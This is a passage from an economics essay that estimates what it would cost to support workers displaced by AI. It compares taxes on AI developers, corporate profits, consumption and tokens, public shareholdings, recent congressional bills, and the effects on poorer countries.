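The table uses a payment of $30,000 a year, a modest version of Lee's "decent government salary". In the first row, the 11 million Americans whom McKinsey expects to need a new occupation by 2035 each receive support for two years, so about 2.4 million receive it at any one time. In the second row, AI displaces 65 million people, as Lee's forecast implies, and the economy creates McKinsey's 41 million new jobs. In the last row, nobody finds another job.

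For comparison, EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026) puts American corporate profits at $4.42 trillion a year, which implies a GDP of about $33 trillion. Federal revenue is usually around 17% of GDP, which would be about $5.6 trillion.

| People supported at one time | Yearly cost | Share of corporate profits | Share of federal revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 million | $73 billion | 1.7% | 1.3% |
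| 24 million | $720 billion | 16% | 13% |
| 65 million | $1.95 trillion | 44% | 35% |

Temporary support on McKinsey's scale is easily affordable. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports that federal tax breaks saved Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia $75 billion in 2025, slightly more than the total cost in the first row. The economist Robert Litan sets out a plan for temporary support in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*.

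The job losses Lee forecasts would cost far more, and the payments are only about half of the total. About three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, as Ramzanali notes, so the government would lose income just as it had to spend more. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) puts the tax on a worker at about a third of what the worker costs to employ. If the average displaced worker costs $80,000 a year to employ, the government loses about $27,000 a year for each one. For 24 million people, that is another $640 billion, which brings the total to $1.36 trillion, or 31% of corporate profits. Lee wrote in 2017 that taxes would also have to make up for the income tax that displaced workers no longer paid.

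### AI companies can't pay for it yet

Ramzanali wrote in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were unprofitable and paid no federal corporate income tax. Anthropic reported its first operating profit, $974 million, for the second quarter of 2026 (Williams, 2026, *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*). Taxing away all of that profit would have supported about 32,000 people for a year. In the third quarter the company made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Even its entire revenue at that pace, $68 billion a year, would support only 2.3 million people.

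The big technology companies make much more. Ramzanali gives the tax breaks and effective tax rates of four of them, from which their American profits can be estimated. Microsoft paid 2.4% instead of the standard 21% and saved $18.7 billion:

$$\frac{18.7}{0.21 - 0.024} \approx 101 \text{ billion dollars}$$

The same calculation for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta brings the total to about $410 billion. Much of that comes from advertising, shopping and older software. If the government took every dollar, the money would cover less than a third of the $1.36 trillion.

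These are today's profits, and Lee's forecast is about 2034. Corporate profits grew by 23% in the past year, while GDP grew by 6% before adjusting for inflation. If AI replaces workers on the scale he expects, whether his balance sheet works will depend on who keeps the money that used to pay them.

### Who keeps a clerk's salary

Suppose the accounts office replaces a clerk who costs $80,000 a year with an agent. The firms most exposed to AI spend three cents on it for each dollar of labour they replace, and at that rate the agent would cost $2,400 a year. The office would save $77,600, ignoring the cost of setting up the agent and checking its work. The government would need about $57,000 to cover the clerk's $30,000 payment and the $27,000 in lost tax.

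So Lee's figures can balance, but only if the government captures about 73% of the gain. If the payment were $10,000 instead, the government would need to capture 47%. The current corporate tax rate of 21% would raise about $16,000 if the whole gain became taxable profit. Growth would help, because an office that uses its agents to win new customers produces more than it saves by replacing the clerk.

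A tax on AI developers would capture little of this gain. They receive $2,400 of the $80,000, so even taxing away all their revenue would cover less than a tenth of the clerk's support. Developers could eventually charge much more, but competition between them makes that difficult.

| Who keeps the gain | Tax on AI developers | Tax on all corporate profits | Tax on consumer spending |
|---|---|---|---|
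| The developer, by charging more | Reaches it | Reaches it | Reaches what the owners spend |
| The employer, as profit | Misses it | Reaches it | Reaches what the owners spend |
| Customers, through lower prices | Misses it | Misses it | Reaches what they spend |

Lee's phrase "AI tycoons" is therefore too narrow, unless it includes people who get rich by using AI. In 2017 he expected enormous profits not only for companies that develop AI but also for those that adopt it, and gave the example of Uber with no human drivers.

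If rival accounting firms all buy AI agents and cut their fees, the gain goes to their customers, and there may be no large fortune to tax. A government could still raise the money by taxing consumer spending, which makes up roughly two-thirds of American GDP. A tax of about 6% on all of it would raise $1.36 trillion, but the usual exemptions for things like rent and medical care might double the rate needed. Displaced workers would also pay the tax. At the 6% rate, someone who spent the whole $30,000 would pay about $1,700 of it in tax, though lower prices would let the rest buy more.

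### Designing the tax

Economists disagree about which of these taxes to rely on. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood recommend consumption taxes for a period when AI displaces labour but people still do most of the consuming. Growiec and his colleagues favour taxing capital or giving everyone a share of it.

Critics of taxing profits usually object that it discourages investment. Korinek and Lockwood respond by separating the return an investor needs from anything above that, which economists call *rent*. Suppose an investor needs a data centre to earn at least $8 million a year and expects it to earn $12 million. A 50% tax on the $4 million of rent would leave $10 million, so the investor would still build it, but a 50% tax on the whole $12 million would leave $6 million, and the investor would put the money elsewhere.

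Lee's idea of taxing the top slice of very large profits is only a rough version of a tax on economic rent, because a large profit can also be a reward for risk. If four out of five AI start-ups fail, investors need a big profit on the fifth to cover the losses on the other four, and a heavy tax on the winner could stop them from backing any of the five.

Other proposals tax computing power or the use of AI. A *token tax* is a charge on each token, the small unit of text that language models read and write. It would be fairly easy to collect because developers already count tokens to bill their customers, and *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) urges researchers to prioritize the idea. Making AI more expensive could also slow displacement, but at present prices the effect would be small. A tax that doubled the price of the accounts office's agent would raise it to $4,800,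 still far below the clerk's cost of $80,000.

Korinek and Lockwood would charge a token tax only when consumers use AI themselves, because taxing businesses would discourage useful investment. An office that replaced its clerk with AI would therefore be exempt, and the government would have to raise the revenue by taxing the gains when people spend them. Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, objects that a tax on AI use would make foreign models more attractive and give the government a way to monitor what people do with AI.

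A consumption tax is harder to avoid by moving profits abroad, and it taxes old fortunes as well as new income. Korinek and Lockwood show that a 25% tax on spending is equivalent to a 20% tax on wages plus a one-off 20% tax on existing wealth, because every dollar of savings buys a fifth less. But tycoons spend very little of what they own, so a founder who makes $10 billion and reinvests nearly all of it pays almost nothing.

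Korinek and Lockwood describe the same problem in a more extreme case, where AI systems or a few owners who already have all they want reinvest almost everything. In that case, they recommend taxing AI capital directly. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at around 4%. A higher tax rate would give people more now but leave less capital to tax later.

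Growiec and colleagues expect taxes on AI services to become useless in the long run. If software can do any task and developers can copy it cheaply, the chips and robots that run it become the scarce resource, and their owners collect most of the income. This applies to an economy where AI can do all essential work. Lee expects most people to still have jobs in 2034, so Korinek and Lockwood's first stage fits his forecast better.

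### Public ownership

A government could also take shares instead of cash. The law professors Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, argue for a tax that makes the public a co-owner of AI. This suits companies such as Anthropic, which can make a loss while their founders are very rich, because shares have value as soon as investors expect future profits. Korinek and Lockwood point out that taking shares also works as insurance. The shares should be worth a great deal if AI displaces tens of millions of workers. They pay little if AI disappoints, but then few people need support.

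A public fund would have to be enormous to support the workers Lee expects AI to displace on its own. A 10% stake in a company worth $1 trillion, paying out 4% a year, yields $4 billion, enough for about 133,000 people. Supporting 24 million would take $18 trillion in assets, more than half of American GDP. Investors who had lost shares to the government might also fear a second levy and build their next company elsewhere. And a government that depends on AI dividends has a reason to be lenient with AI companies, even when they displace more workers.

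Growiec and colleagues want each citizen to own a share of the capital but not be allowed to sell it. Otherwise people who need money will sell to people who have it, and ownership will become concentrated again.

Profits and capital cross borders much more easily than workers do. A company can shift profits by assigning its software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and paying that subsidiary to use it. One remedy is to base what a company owes on its sales in each country, which Growiec and colleagues mention as a way to set contributions to a public fund. A company that moved its headquarters to Ireland would then still owe money on its sales to American customers.

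### Bills in Congress

The proposal closest to Lee's stipend is a bill that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced with two colleagues on 7 August 2026 (Representative Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). It would tax AI tokens and spend the money on jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). CFi.CN reports that the tax would begin only if AI pushed up unemployment, starting at 2% to 3% and rising automatically as more people lost work.

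The starting rate would raise very little compared with the cost of supporting the workers Lee expects AI to displace. A 3% tax on all of Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter pace, would raise about $2 billion a year, enough to pay 68,000 people $30,000 each. The automatic increase is more useful, since Congress wouldn't have to agree on a new tax during a crisis.

In September, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona proposed an "AI Horizon Fund" (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'*, 2026). Taxes on AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies would pay for worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits. Because the taxes cover advertising, the fund could collect money from a profitable business while AI is still losing money. Both bills remain proposals.

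Some of the people Lee would tax agree with him in principle. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested in May 2025 that about 3% of AI companies' revenue could go to the government for redistribution. According to CFi.CN, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates and executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly supported taxes or public shareholdings. A 3% tax is much easier for a company to support than the heavy taxes Lee proposes in his book.

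### Countries without tycoons

Lee has become more optimistic about where his plan could work. In 2017 he thought only the United States and China would have enough successful AI businesses to pay for it. Quartz's *The list of countries that will benefit from the AI revolution* reports his warning that countries with large populations and no AI companies were "not in good shape". Now he says the finances can work for "most countries", although most still have no large AI developer. He may be counting on taxes on companies that use AI, which a country can collect without having a large developer of its own.

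Poor countries have less work for AI to take. The IMF estimates that AI will affect about 60% of jobs in rich countries but 26% in the poorest. Low wages also protect jobs, because employers save less by automating them, as with the dishwashing robot.

People who do office work for customers abroad, such as call-centre staff, are most at risk. In a hypothetical country with a GDP of $100 billion and tax revenue of $15 billion, a million people answer calls for American companies and bring in $6,000 each. If the companies switch to AI agents, the country loses $6 billion of income and, at its average tax rate, $900 million of tax revenue. Paying each displaced worker $2,000 costs another $2 billion. The lost revenue and the payments together equal about 19% of the tax the government collected before the switch.

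That country cannot tax the gain, because the AI developer, the companies that saved money and the customers who may pay less are all American. The government can tax its own citizens' subscriptions to foreign AI services, as many countries already do with other digital services, but that revenue is not tied to the calls its people used to answer. In Growiec and colleagues' model, foreign owners reduce a country's income in exactly the same way as AI systems that keep their earnings.

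Sharing AI wealth internationally by paying $1,000 a year to 100 million displaced people would cost $100 billion, which is only about 2.3% of American corporate profits but nearly half of the development aid that rich countries gave in 2024. The United States and China would both have to agree to tax their companies to benefit foreigners, and a country that refused could attract companies from those that joined. More than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax in 2021, but the United States has since obtained an exemption from its main rules for American companies.

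In 2017 Lee predicted a harsher arrangement, in which poor countries would become "economic dependents" of whichever country supplied their AI. They would accept welfare payments in return for letting that country's companies keep profiting from their people. They would have trouble asking for larger payments, because the country paying them could also cut off their AI software.
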